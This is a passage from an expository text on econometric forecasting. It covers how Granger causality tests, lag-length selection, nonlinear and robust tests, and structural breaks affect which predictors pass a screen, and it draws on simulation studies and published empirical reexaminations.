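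Gradual shrinkage did better than a sharp cutoff, and both did much better than using everything. But for the typical series, none of the three improved on five components chosen without using the target.

Paye's most successful volatility forecasts also avoided selecting predictors. They were simple combinations of forecasts, including an equal-weighted average of forecasts that each used one macroeconomic variable. With n such forecasts, the average gives each variable's estimated effect a weight of 1/n, so averaging shrinks every coefficient without testing any. These combinations often beat the benchmark significantly, although the gains were small and became weaker when the test period left out the 1970s.

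## Simulation evidence on false positives and missed signals

The theory so far mostly assumes that the analyst knows how many lags to use, that the relations are linear and that every relevant series is in the data. Forecasters can rarely be sure of any of this. Researchers measure the resulting errors with simulated data, where they know which candidates have real predictive content and can count false positives and missed signals.

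### How information criteria choose the lag length

For a VAR with q series, p lags and T observations, the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) both have the form

$$IC(p) = \ln|\hat{\Sigma}_p| + \frac{c_T}{T}\,p\,q^2$$

The first term measures the overall size of the model's errors, which shrinks as lags are added. The second penalizes the q² coefficients that each lag brings. The AIC sets c to 2 and the BIC sets it to ln T, so the BIC penalizes lags more heavily when there are more than seven observations. The analyst uses the lag length with the lowest total.

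The AIC tends to select too many lags and the BIC too few. Bruns and Stern explain why short records make this worse. The apparent gain in fit from a useless lag varies more from sample to sample when data are scarce, but the penalty takes no account of that variation. For two series with normal errors, the approximate chance that each criterion prefers four lags to a correct three is:

| Usable observations | AIC | BIC |
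|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 5% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Very long record | 9% | 0% |

Unneeded lags lead to false positives partly because the AIC adds them when they happen to fit the sample well. Some of that chance fit comes from the candidate's coefficient, and the Granger test then uses the same data to test that coefficient. In a long record of two series, the squared t-statistic of a useless candidate's extra lag averages 2.6 when the AIC selects the longer model, compared with 1 when there is no such selection.

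Tests with a chi-squared cutoff, such as the Toda–Yamamoto test, have a further problem. The cutoff treats the error variance as known, but a long regression on a short record leaves little data for estimating it. A rough calculation for a 5% Toda–Yamamoto test, with one extra lag that the test leaves out, gives these false positive rates:

| Lags tested | 30 observations | 55 observations |
|---|---|---|
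| 1 | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 7.4% |

The F test's cutoff accounts for uncertainty in the estimated variance, so the F version is the better choice for short records when the software offers both.

### Lag choice in short economic records

Bruns and Stern simulated the whole procedure, from choosing the lags to running the test. They generated pairs of nonstationary series, X and Y, from a VAR with three lags. X helped to predict Y but not the reverse, so they could test each pair for one real effect and one absent effect. They used eight processes, which differed in the strength of the effect, whether the series were cointegrated and whether their errors were correlated.

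The records had at least 30 observations and averaged between 35 and 60, which is typical of annual economic data that start around 1970 or quarterly data that start around 1990. For each record, the number of lags (from one to five) was chosen with the AIC or the BIC, and the Toda–Yamamoto test was then run.

The AIC often selected more than three lags and the BIC often fewer, but both selected too many when the lag length left few degrees of freedom. Bruns and Stern show the distribution of p-values for each lag length. When there was no effect, p-values tended to be smaller in models with too many lags and larger in models with too few. Tests of the real effect mostly gave p-values below 0.05, so false positives were a bigger problem than missed signals.

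A further simulation generated 10,000 pairs at each of 11 record lengths between 30 and 55. The Toda–Yamamoto test produced too many false positives in the shortest records even with the correct three lags, which agrees with the calculation above.

These simulations closely resemble forecasting annual economic series, except that the relation between the two simulated series never changes. They are less relevant to forecasting hourly electricity demand, where a forecaster may have tens of thousands of observations and a few extra lags do little harm.

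### Trying several lag lengths

Bruns and Stern (2019), in *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, describe how researchers can estimate models with different lag lengths and publish only those with significant results. A forecaster makes the same mistake by trying five lag lengths and keeping the best p-value. If the five tests were independent, the chance that a useless candidate passes at least one of them at the 5% level would be

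$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 = 0.226$$

The true rate is lower than 23% because the tests overlap. For example, the test with five lags includes all the lags in the test with four. With lag lengths of one to five and a long record, the rate is about 12%. About 56 of the 480 useless candidates in the earlier example would then pass, compared with 24 if the forecaster had fixed the lag length in advance. Korfiatis's program carries the same risk when the user gives it a range of lag lengths.

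Hacker and Hatemi-J (2012), in *A bootstrap test for causality with endogenous lag length choice*, argue that any assessment of a Granger test should account for how the analyst chooses the lags from the data. A bootstrap can do this by generating many sets of artificial data in which the predictor has no effect and repeating the lag selection in each one. The forecaster then compares the real result with the artificial ones, so the comparison allows for the chance that lag selection itself made the result look significant.

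### Choosing lags for the Granger test itself

The AIC and BIC measure how well the whole model fits, whereas a Granger test examines only the candidate predictor's lags. In *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues propose two lag-selection methods that focus on the candidate. One runs the Granger test at every lag length and selects the length with the lowest p-value.

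The other, a sequential test, keeps the target's own lags fixed at the maximum and removes the candidate's lags one at a time, starting with the longest. When removing a lag significantly worsens the fit, the test stops and keeps that lag. If no removal does, the candidate is taken to have no effect.

The simulations tested the methods on series of 1,000 points. Each target was the sum of four smoothed random signals, delayed by 7 to 21 steps, plus noise. The table shows the average error, in steps, in the selected lag length. The figures for the sequential test cover only the real relations it detected.

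| Noise | AIC | BIC | Lowest p-value | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 4.2 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| High | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Both new methods located the delay much better than the AIC or BIC when noise was high. But as a screen, the sequential test passed about 19% of the unrelated pairs. Sylvester and colleagues expected this rate, because 21 steps at the 1% level give a cumulative error of 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%. The test missed at most 7% of the real relations, but only a sixth of the pairs were related, so about half of the pairs that passed were false positives. To hold the cumulative error to 5%, a forecaster would need a level of about 0.24% at each step, which would miss more of the weak relations.

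Sylvester and colleagues write that choosing the lag length with the lowest p-value needs no correction for multiple testing, because a correction would not change which lag length has the lowest one. They are right about choosing the lag length, but that p-value is the smallest of 21, so a forecaster cannot also use it to decide whether the candidate passes the screen.

The artificial data resemble machine sensor readings more than economic series, because each signal arrives after a fixed delay. Economic effects often spread over several months, so there may be no single correct lag.

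### A check on published energy studies

Many economists have run Granger tests between energy use and economic output, with conflicting results. To find out whether overfitting had affected these published findings, Bruns and Stern collected 23 studies that used the Toda–Yamamoto test, with 126 results in each direction.

They analysed the results with a meta-regression, a regression in which each observation is a published result. They converted each p-value into a z-score, so that smaller p-values gave higher scores. They then estimated

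$$z_i = \alpha + \beta\sqrt{df_i} + \gamma\,p_i + e_i$$

Here df is the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients, and p is now the lag length. If an effect is real, studies with more data should find stronger evidence for it, so β should be positive. A real effect that gives a z-score of 1.5 with 16 degrees of freedom should give about 3 with 64. If there is no effect, more data should not raise the z-scores, even if researchers publish only significant results. Studies with less data then need larger chance estimates to reach significance, but their p-values end up similar to those of studies with more data.

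Overfitting produces high z-scores in the smallest studies, which can push β down in the meta-regression and hide a real effect. Including the lag length in the meta-regression corrects for this. In simulations, the meta-regression with this correction wrongly found an effect less than 5% of the time, even when every simulated study had searched until it got a significant result.

The published studies reported many more significant results than the 5% that chance would produce:

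| Other variables in the model | Results in each direction | Energy predicts output (p < 0.05) | Output predicts energy (p < 0.05) | Median df | Median lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 20% | 27% | 35 | 1 |
| Capital and labour | 41 | 49% | 46% | 14 | 3 |
| Other | 19 | 11% | 37% | 21 | 1 |

The models with capital and labour had the most significant results although they had the fewest degrees of freedom. In the meta-regression, β was close to zero in both directions, at −0.05 (standard error 0.12) for energy predicting output and 0.04 (standard error 0.15) for the reverse. Each extra lag raised the z-score by about 0.75, enough to lower a p-value from 0.20 to about 0.06. Bruns and Stern concluded that the studies gave no evidence of a genuine relation and that overfitting explained much of the excess significance. Overfitting cannot explain the significant results from models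 with one lag, which they attribute to selective publication.

The meta-regression casts more doubt on the published results than on any link between energy and output. When Bruns and Stern let β differ between the three groups of models, its standard error for models without other variables rose to 0.47 in one direction and 1.53 in the other, so that version could have missed a sizable effect. Their earlier work with a larger set of studies found some evidence that output predicts energy use in models that include energy prices, but only one of the 23 studies in the meta-regression included prices.

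A meta-regression also cannot correct an error that all the studies share. In a blog post about the study, Stern gives the example of energy use appearing to predict output because it is highly correlated with capital. A long list of published Granger results is therefore a poor reason for a forecaster to include a predictor, especially if the significant results come from short records and models with many lags.

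### Effects that a straight line misses

As in the earlier example of temperature and electricity demand, the standard Granger test can miss a candidate whose effect is U-shaped. Jha (2026), in *Distributional Granger Causality*, simulates such an effect with a target that depends on the square of the candidate:

$$y_t = 0.3\,y_{t-1} + s\,(x_{t-1}^2 - 1) + e_t$$

If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, its coefficient in a linear regression is zero. With s = 0.5 and normal errors of variance 1, a model that includes x² would nearly halve the squared forecast error, but a forecaster relying on the linear test would have no reason to keep x.

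If the forecaster suspects a U-shaped relation, the simplest remedy is to add the candidate's square to the test. This reduces the test's power somewhat when the relation is linear. If a test of one coefficient detects a linear effect 80% of the time, a test that also covers the square detects it only about 71% of the time.

Kernel methods can fit many kinds of curve, so the forecaster does not have to guess the shape in advance. They compare observations by how similar their lagged values are. Murphy and Benavoli (2026), in *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels*, introduce a kernel method based on Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution over possible curves. Their model estimates a length scale for every lag of every candidate predictor. A very long length scale means that the prediction hardly changes when that lag changes, so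 the method drops the lag. It keeps a candidate if at least one of its lags has a length scale below 50, a threshold chosen by experiment.

One study compared a new kernel method with three other kernel methods and with PCMCI, a causal discovery method. PCMCI first uses repeated independence tests to shorten the list of possible causes of each series, then tests the remaining links again. The study tested the methods on 19 artificial systems, some with 20 or more series, using 250 or 500 observations. It scored them by F1, which is high only when a method finds most of the real links and reports few false ones. With 500 observations, the study estimated a probability close to 1 that the new method's F1 was better than PCMCI's by a margin that matters in practice, and a probability of 0.85 that it beat an established kernel version of the Granger test.

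In some systems with little or no noise, the older kernel methods produced more false links as the record grew longer, because their fixed settings made the calculations unstable.

Murphy and Benavoli gave every method the true lag length, which removes one of the main sources of error in practice. Several of their systems also have far less noise than economic or sales data, so nonlinear effects are easier to detect. All five methods in the main comparison can detect such effects, so the results do not show how many signals an ordinary Granger test would have missed.

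Neural networks can also serve as a Granger test. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2020), in *Granger causality detection in high-dimensional systems using feedforward neural networks*, feed the lags of all the series into a network and penalise the weights on each input's outgoing connections. A candidate fails the screen if the penalty sets all the weights from its lags to zero, because the network then no longer uses it.

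A neural network with too many nodes can lead the method to report relations that do not exist. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues first choose the number of nodes based on how much information passes from the inputs to the output. In their simulations, this reduced both false positives and missed signals, for linear and nonlinear relations. Such a screen is most useful to a forecaster who already plans to use a neural network, because a linear model could not use a nonlinear relation that the screen found.

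### Effects on variance and tails

A candidate can also change how uncertain the target is without changing its expected value. In another of Jha's designs, the candidate's last value affects only the size of the random error:

$$y_t = 0.3\,y_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 + s\,x_{t-1}^2}\;e_t$$

With s = 1 and normal errors, a 95% forecast interval should extend about 2 units either side of the forecast when x is 0 and about 4.4 units when x is 2. The best point forecast is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who wants a low MSFE is right to drop this candidate. Dropping it misses a signal only for someone who needs the interval or the risk of an extreme value, such as a bank estimating possible losses or a power company planning reserve capacity.

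Tests exist for effects on the variance, the upper and lower tails, and other features of the distribution. Running them all and keeping any candidate that passes at least one produces too many false positives. In Jha's simulations, the false positive rate was 13% with 250 observations and 16% with 500, instead of 5%.

Jha's alternative starts with an error budget of 5% and spends part of it on each test. The procedure uses earlier results, and a measure of how far the model's errors depart from a normal distribution, to decide which test to run next. Its false positive rate was 4.8% with 250 observations and 3.2% with 500. The table shows how often it detected the strongest effects, compared with a benchmark that knows in advance which feature to test:

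| What the candidate affects | Observations | Jha's procedure | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linearly | 250 | 84% | 97% |
| | 500 | 99% | 100% |
| Mean, through its square | 250 | 100% | 100% |
| | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| Variance, through its square | 250 | 55% | 60% |
| | 500 | 76% | 75% |
| Variance, when x is positive | 250 | 63% | 44% |
| | 500 | 84% | 68% |

The procedure can beat the benchmark, which tests only one feature, because an effect on the variance also shows up in the tails. Its main weakness is in the ordinary case of a linear effect on the mean. With 250 observations, it missed 16% of these signals, while the benchmark missed 3%. A forecaster interested only in the expected value would do better with the standard test, perhaps with squared terms added.

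Jha used heavy-tailed, skewed errors, which are common in financial returns, but each simulation had only one candidate predictor. A forecaster screening hundreds would still need to correct for multiple testing, and variance effects that are hard to detect at the 5% level would be much harder to detect at the stricter level this correction requires.

### Hidden series and causal discovery

When a hidden series drives both the candidate and the target, a Granger test often passes the candidate. Some causal discovery methods try to reject such candidates. Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing (2020), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series*, propose a method called SyPI, which runs two tests on each candidate:

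1. Is the candidate's current value related to a later value of the target, given the target's value one period before that and one chosen value from each of the other candidates? If not, reject the candidate.
2. Given the candidate's current value as well, is its previous value still related to the target? If so, reject the candidate.

The second test exposes a hidden driver. Suppose a candidate usually stays close to its previous value and now stands at 10. If it was also at 10 last period, the hidden driver probably contributed little. If it was at 2, the driver has probably just pushed it up and will push the target up as well. The previous value therefore helps predict the target even when the current value is known. If instead the candidate itself affects the target and no hidden series drives both, the previous value adds nothing to what the current value provides.

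Mastakouri and colleagues simulated random networks with up to eight candidates and two hidden series, using 500 to 3,000 observations. They counted a candidate as a false positive if it did not cause the target, directly or indirectly. With more than 500 observations, SyPI had a false positive rate below 1%, but it missed 12% to 45% of the direct causes, mostly in large, dense networks.

Further simulations compared SyPI with other methods on networks that contained hidden series, using 2,000 observations. Lasso-Granger, which uses the Lasso to select lagged predictors, had a false positive rate of up to 16%. SyPI's rate on the same networks was below 1%, and it missed a similar or smaller share of the causes. In a separate comparison, PCMCI had a false positive rate of up to 25% and missed about 25% of the causes, while SyPI had a false positive rate below 1.5% but missed 20% to 40% of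 the direct causes. These networks violated PCMCI's basic assumption that no common driver is hidden.

The simulated networks suited SyPI because they met the method's assumptions. The target never affected the candidates, each effect had a single lag, and hidden series that directly affected the target did not depend on their own past values. Real economic data often break all three conditions. For example, interest rates respond to inflation, and an unmeasured business cycle lasts for years. The simulated effects were also strong, with coefficients between 0.7 and 0.95, and few economic forecasters have 2,000 observations.

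Mastakouri and colleagues also tried SyPI on European dairy prices, with fewer than 180 observations per country and looser thresholds. They expected the price of raw milk to drive the price of butter. SyPI selected only raw milk for Ireland, and raw milk and Edam cheese for Germany. It selected nothing in the British data, which did not include raw milk.

That last result is correct for someone looking for causes, but a forecaster could lose useful predictors if other dairy prices respond to raw milk sooner than butter does. The simulations count all such candidates as false positives, so the 16% for Lasso-Granger includes an unknown number of useful predictors. A forecaster might still prefer real causes, hoping that their relation to the target will last longer, but these simulations can't test that because the relations in them never change.

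## The historical record of predictors that passed the test

In real economic data, the relation between a predictor and its target often changes. A candidate can therefore pass a Granger test on forty years of data because of a link that ended long ago, or fail because the link is recent. To find out how common this is, researchers have run the test on large sets of predictors and compared the results with how well those predictors forecast in different periods.

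### Seven countries and two forecast periods

Stock and Watson ran the largest check of this kind, after reviewing 93 articles and working papers on forecasting output and inflation. Forecasts based on the money supply had become unreliable in the 1970s and early 1980s, and many researchers had turned to interest rates, share prices and other asset prices. By the 1990s some of these predictors were failing too.

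They collected quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country had up to 43 series, mostly asset prices, along with measures of economic activity, wages, goods prices and money. Some series could enter as either levels or changes, so a country had up to 73 candidate predictors. The targets were two measures of output growth and two of inflation.

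Every candidate went through two in-sample tests on the full record, a Granger test with four lags and the Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR) test, which checks whether the relation is stable. The QLR test splits the record at each date in the middle 70% and measures how much the constant and the candidate's coefficients differ between the two parts. It then compares the largest result with a cutoff that allows for the search over dates.

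Stock and Watson then simulated forecasts from 1971 onwards, using only earlier data each time, and calculated the relative MSFE against an AR benchmark for 1971–84 and 1985–99. The forecast results in the table are for two quarters ahead:

| Share of predictors that | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the Granger test at the 5% level | 40% | 44% |
| Showed instability in the QLR test at the 5% level | 77% | 66% |
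| Did both | 32% | 32% |
| Beat the AR benchmark in 1971–84 | 31% | 28% |
| Beat it in 1985–99 | 30% | 39% |
| Beat it in both periods | 9% | 12% |

If success in the two periods were independent, about 9% of the inflation predictors (31% × 30%) and 11% of the output predictors would have beaten the benchmark in both. The actual shares are almost the same, so a predictor that had worked in the first period was hardly more likely to work in the second than one picked at random. Results for four and eight quarters ahead were similar.

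The Granger test did not identify the predictors that kept forecasting well. When Stock and Watson looked only at predictors that had passed it, performance in the two periods was about as unrelated as it was for the whole set. Passing did not indicate stability either. Based on the shares in the table, about 80% of the inflation predictors that passed were unstable, compared with 75% of those that failed. For output predictors, the shares were 73% and 61%.

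Measures of economic activity, such as unemployment and industrial production, predicted inflation best. They passed the Granger test 63% of the time and were the only group that usually improved on the benchmark. Even so, 78% of these relations showed instability.

### The term spread as a predictor of growth

The term spread is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Economists usually explain its predictive value through monetary policy. A central bank that tightens policy pushes short rates up relative to long ones, and the economy then slows. The table shows relative MSFEs for forecasts of GDP growth four quarters ahead that use the spread as a predictor. A dash means the data start too late.

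| Country | Granger test on the full record | Relative MSFE, 1971–84 | Relative MSFE, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Passes at 1% | – | 0.67 |
| France | Passes at 1% | – | 1.04 |
| Germany | Passes at 1% | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| United States | Passes at 1% | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Italy | Fails at 10% | – | 1.11 |
| Japan | Fails at 10% | – | 0.83 |
| United Kingdom | Fails at 10% | – | 1.35 |

In the United States, the spread halved the squared forecast error in the first period and more than doubled it in the second. Screening the spread country by country with these tests would have kept it in three countries where it made the later forecasts worse and dropped it in Japan, where it reduced the squared error by 17%. The comparison is not exact, because the Granger tests used a one-quarter horizon and the forecasts used a four-quarter horizon.

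Forecasts published at the time were also mixed. In 1989, Robert Laurent used the term spread to predict an imminent US recession. Campbell Harvey, using similar information, forecast slower growth but no contraction up to the third quarter of 1990. The economy peaked in July of that year and then went into recession.

### Could chance explain the reversals?

A relative MSFE calculated over 14 or 15 years is noisy, so some predictors would switch from success to failure even if nothing had changed. To estimate how many, Stock and Watson took 788 combinations of country, predictor and target with complete data and fitted a two-variable VAR to each. They then drew from these models at random to generate 5,000 pairs of artificial series, each with constant coefficients and as long as the real records.

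The change in relative MSFE between the two periods varied more in the real data than in the simulation. The middle half of the changes spanned 0.34 in the real data, compared with 0.12 in the simulation, and the middle 80% spanned 1.00, compared with 0.27. Stable relations would therefore be very unlikely to produce so many large reversals.

The simulation also held the variance of the shocks constant, but the US economy became much calmer in the mid-1980s. The AR benchmark's root mean squared error for GDP growth fell from 3.19 percentage points in the first period to 1.31 in the second, so its MSFE fell by more than 80%. If errors in a candidate's estimated coefficients add 5% to the MSFE in the volatile period, the same errors would add about 30% in the calm one. A predictor can therefore go from slightly useful to harmful even if its true coefficients don't change.

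In a 2021 review, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Barbara Rossi made the more general point that a change in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in how well it forecasts. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to track forecasting performance over time instead of relying on tests for breaks in the coefficients. However, calmer conditions are unlikely to explain most of Stock and Watson's reversals, because they also found widespread instability using a version of the QLR test that allows for changes in the error variance.

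### How far the results apply to screening

Stock and Watson ran their Granger tests on the full record to 1999, including the years being forecast, which a forecaster would not have had. Including those years usually makes a screen look better, so it is surprising that the tests were so uninformative. But a test on data up to 1984 would have measured only the earlier relation, and might have selected different predictors.

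Most of the candidates were included because earlier researchers had found them useful, so the list contained few of the worthless series that a screen is meant to remove. A forecaster who starts with hundreds of unselected series could learn more from a Granger test than these results suggest.

A weak but steady predictor can also fail by chance to beat the benchmark in both periods. The low power of out-of-sample comparisons, which Inoue and Kilian emphasised, explains some of the gap between the 40% that passed and the 9% that succeeded in both periods. The relations also overlap heavily, with both nominal and real share prices on the list, for example, so there is less independent evidence than the number of tests implies.

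### Predictors of stock returns

Finance has a similar record. Stock returns depend very little on their own past, so a regression of returns on an earlier value of a predictor is close to a Granger test with one lag. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch showed in 2008 that most well-known predictors of the equity premium (the return on shares minus the return on safe assets) had forecast poorly out of sample.

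Goyal, Welch and Zafirov later repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021, adding 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study. Over a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample, and only a small number did reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample. The samples included the years in which the original researchers had found the relations, which should have favoured the variables.

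These results cannot show which relations ended and which never existed. Given selective publication, some of the 29 were probably false positives. Others may have been real patterns that disappeared because investors traded on them.

### How a relation that has ended can still pass

Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, explain why in-sample tests find so many predictors that later fail. They show that in a large sample the usual F test will indicate Granger causality if it existed in any part of the record, while the results of out-of-sample tests depend on when the causality existed and where the forecasts start.

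An example with 160 quarters of data shows the effect. Let the candidate x and the error e be independent random series with variance 1, and let the candidate's coefficient change once:

$$y_{t+1} = \beta_t x_t + e_{t+1}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.4 \text{ for 100 quarters, then } 0 \text{ for 60}$$

A regression on the whole record estimates the average coefficient, which is 0.25. Its t-statistic is typically about 3, so the candidate passes at the 1% level. While the link lasted, the candidate reduced the MSFE from 1.16 to 1, a relative MSFE of 0.86. Afterwards it had no predictive value, but a forecaster who re-estimated the model on all past data would have kept giving it a positive coefficient. As a result, the relative MSFE averages about 1.10 over the last 60 quarters.

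In the reverse order, the coefficient is 0 for the first 100 quarters and 0.4 for the last 60. The average coefficient is 0.15 and the t-statistic is about 1.8, too low to pass at the 5% level. The screen would drop a candidate that could reduce the squared error by 14% from then on.

Clark and McCracken found that out-of-sample tests are good at showing whether a candidate predictor still has predictive power at the end of the record, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Some of these tests detect it much more often than others. Tests that scale the difference in squared errors like an F-statistic usually had more power than the more common ones built like a t-statistic.

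Clark and McCracken examined two US relations, the term spread as a predictor of GDP growth and share prices as a predictor of industrial production. Both relations had breaks in the mid-1980s. The predictors passed the in-sample test and improved the forecasts for 1971–85, but not those for 1986–2000. When they simulated data with the same breaks, Clark and McCracken reproduced this pattern. Breaks are therefore enough to explain the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample results for these two predictors, though low power may still contribute to it for others.

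### Tests that allow the relation to change

The ordinary Granger test works worst when a predictor's effect changes sign. Suppose the coefficient is 0.4 for the first 80 quarters and −0.4 for the next 80. The average over the full sample is zero, so the predictor looks useless however strong the relation was in each half.

Rossi published a test in 2005 that can detect such a candidate. The null hypothesis is that the coefficient is zero throughout the record, so either a constant nonzero coefficient or a changing one can lead to rejection. For a possible break date t in a record of length T, let b₁ be the estimate from the data before that date and b₂ the estimate from the data after it. The test combines two quantities:

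$$\frac{t}{T}\,b_1 + \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)b_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_1 - b_2$$

The average is approximately the full-sample estimate that the ordinary test uses, and the difference measures the change. In the example, the expected t-statistic is zero for the average and about 5 for the difference of 0.8. Since the analyst does not know the break date, the procedure repeats the calculation for all dates except those near the ends of the record. It then averages the results, giving most weight to the dates with the strongest evidence.

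Rossi and Wang (2019), in *Vector autoregressive-based Granger causality test in the presence of instabilities*, describe versions of the robust test for VARs and provide a Stata command. They note that the robust test has more power than the traditional one when relations are unstable. If the relation is constant, the robust test loses some power because it also searches for changes that did not happen.

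A pass means that the candidate had predictive content in at least part of the record, possibly one that ended twenty years ago. The robust test can pass a candidate whose link is recent or has changed sign, but it can also pass more candidates whose link has disappeared. It therefore works best alongside a check of recent forecasts.

### Exchange rates and commodity prices

The best-known application of the robust test is *Can Exchange Rates Forecast Commodity Prices?* (Chen, Rogoff and Rossi, 2010), which covers Australia, Canada, Chile, New Zealand and South Africa. Commodities provide between a quarter and well over half of these countries' export earnings. If currency traders expect export prices to rise, they should bid up the currency now, so the exchange rate may contain information about future commodity prices.

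The researchers built a price index of each country's commodity exports and tested whether quarterly changes in the exchange rate predicted changes in the index. The data ended in early 2008. At the 5% level, the ordinary Granger test found a link only for South Africa, while Rossi's robust test found one for Australia, Canada and South Africa. In the opposite direction, from commodity prices to exchange rates, the ordinary test found no links and Rossi's test found links for three countries.

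Bork, Rovira Kaltwasser and colleagues (2023) re-examined the same data in *Exchange Rates do not Predict Commodity Prices* and disputed what looked like clear evidence that ordinary tests discard useful predictors. Their main objection is that Chen and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that the exchange rate's coefficient and the constant were both zero. The constant allows for drift, a steady average change in the target. If commodity prices tend to rise by 1% a quarter, the test can reject this null hypothesis even when the exchange rate is useless as a predictor.

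Bork and colleagues therefore tested the exchange rate's coefficient alone. The table compares the p-values for exchange rates as predictors of commodity prices:

| Country | Ordinary test, with constant | Robust test, with constant | Ordinary test, exchange rate only | Robust test, exchange rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Canada | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
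| Chile | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| New Zealand | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| South Africa | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

When the constant is left out of the hypothesis, each test finds one link. South Africa is the only country where the robust test finds a link that the ordinary test misses, and its data cover only 56 quarters. Chen and colleagues dated the break in that relation to the end of 2005, and the nine quarters after it are very little evidence for a new relation.

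The out-of-sample results changed even more. Chen and colleagues had compared each country's exchange-rate forecasts with three benchmarks, two of which leave out the commodity index's own past. Commodity price changes are autocorrelated, so against those two benchmarks an exchange rate can look useful only because it is correlated with the missing lag. Bork and colleagues also found a programming error that squared a quantity twice and so overstated the significance of the results.

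The original code gave 13 significant results out of 15 at the 10% level. Correcting the error left six, and counting only comparisons with the AR benchmark left one. That result, for New Zealand, was no longer significant under the Clark–West test. MSFEs relative to the AR benchmark ranged from 0.99 to 1.12, and only Chile's was below 1.

Part of the original evidence does not depend on the constant. When Chen and colleagues tested the exchange rate alone as a predictor of a global commodity index, the ordinary test was significant at the 5% level for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The robust test was also significant for Chile, where the p-value fell from 0.06 to below 0.01. Bork and colleagues found that results for global indices varied with the index and the period. From 2008 to 2021, for example, exchange rates predicted the International Monetary Fund's index in several tests but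 never predicted Moody's index.

They also extended the national data to 2021. Three of the five exchange rates then passed both the in-sample and out-of-sample tests. For Australia, they examined ten commodities separately and found significant gains for nine. But almost all of the improvement came around the financial crisis in late 2008, when the exchange rate fell sharply and most commodity prices followed a little later. The exchange rate did not noticeably help before or after that episode.

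The case is therefore weak evidence that ordinary screening discards useful predictors. A relation that changes sign can escape an ordinary Granger test, as the arithmetic above shows, but most of the links the robust test seemed to find here were drift in commodity prices. The later results also show that a single episode can make a candidate pass. A plot of the cumulative difference between the two models' squared errors, like the one Bork and colleagues used, quickly reveals this because it shows one jump for a lucky episode instead of the gradual rise that a steady predictor produces.

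### Selecting predictors when coefficients change

Forecasters who suspect that relations have changed often give recent data more weight or drop old data. When they have many candidate predictors, they also have to decide whether to do this when selecting predictors or only when estimating the final model. In *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023) recommend selecting predictors on the full record with equal weights, and giving recent data more weight only when estimating the forecasting model.

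They argue that selection has to expose pure noise series, and that old data are as good as new data for this because such series have no relation to the target in any period. Discarding old data only makes the test less precise. If the weight on each observation falls by 5% for every quarter of age, a record of 160 quarters contains about as much information as 39 equally weighted quarters, and an expected t-statistic of 4 for a steady predictor falls to 2.

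The method, OCMT, tests candidates one at a time against strict critical values, using each candidate's average net effect over the record. Chudik and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the probability of keeping every signal and no pure noise approaches one, even if the coefficients and the correlations among candidates change, though the method may also keep proxy signals. A candidate counts as a signal if its average effect is nonzero in every long record, or shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√T.

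In the earlier example, the candidate whose link ended 60 quarters ago has a t-statistic of about 3 on the full record, so an ordinary 5% test keeps it. If the forecaster then estimates the model with weights that fall by 5% for each quarter back in time, its coefficient drops from 0.25 to about 0.02. The predictor then does little harm, although estimation noise from the smaller effective sample adds about 2.6% to the MSFE.

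Equal weights work less well for a link that began recently. In the reversed example, weighting raises the candidate's expected t-statistic from 1.8 to 2.4, which would pass a 5% test but is below the critical value of 3.9 that OCMT uses for 100 candidates. A candidate whose effect changes sign and averages zero is even harder to detect with equal weights. Chudik and colleagues treat such candidates as weak signals, which OCMT generally cannot distinguish from noise unless they are correlated with a stronger signal. Rossi's test was designed to detect effects that change over time in this way.

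The theory also assumes that the coefficients change independently of the candidates. This may not hold for the term spread, because a change in monetary policy can affect both the spread and its relation to growth. An earlier draft, *Variable Selection and Forecasting in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Structural Breaks* (2020), further assumes there are no hidden signals, so it uses only the first round of OCMT.

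Chudik and colleagues tested the advice on monthly returns for 28 stocks in the Dow Jones index, output growth in 33 countries, and euro-area growth. The candidate predictors for euro-area growth were forecasts from 25 professionals surveyed by the European Central Bank. Giving recent data more weight at the selection stage raised the MSFE and lowered the share of forecasts with the right direction. OCMT with equal weights at that stage also did better overall than the Lasso, the adaptive Lasso and boosting. These results support using the whole record to choose predictors, but they are weaker evidence on whether to select at all, because they compare ways of selecting.

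### Averaging forecasts instead of choosing predictors

Stock and Watson attributed the indicators' forecasting failures to the limits of standard models and tests, which assume a constant relation, rather than to an absence of predictive relations in the economy. Many of the improvements over the AR benchmark were statistically significant while they lasted. Changes in monetary policy, financial institutions and the kinds of shocks hitting an economy could make an indicator useful in one decade and useless in the next.

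Two obvious responses to changing coefficients are to use a model that lets them vary and to estimate over a short window. Stock and Watson wrote that neither had produced useful forecasts in small models of the US economy. Both adapt faster, but they estimate each coefficient from less data, and the extra noise often outweighs the gain.

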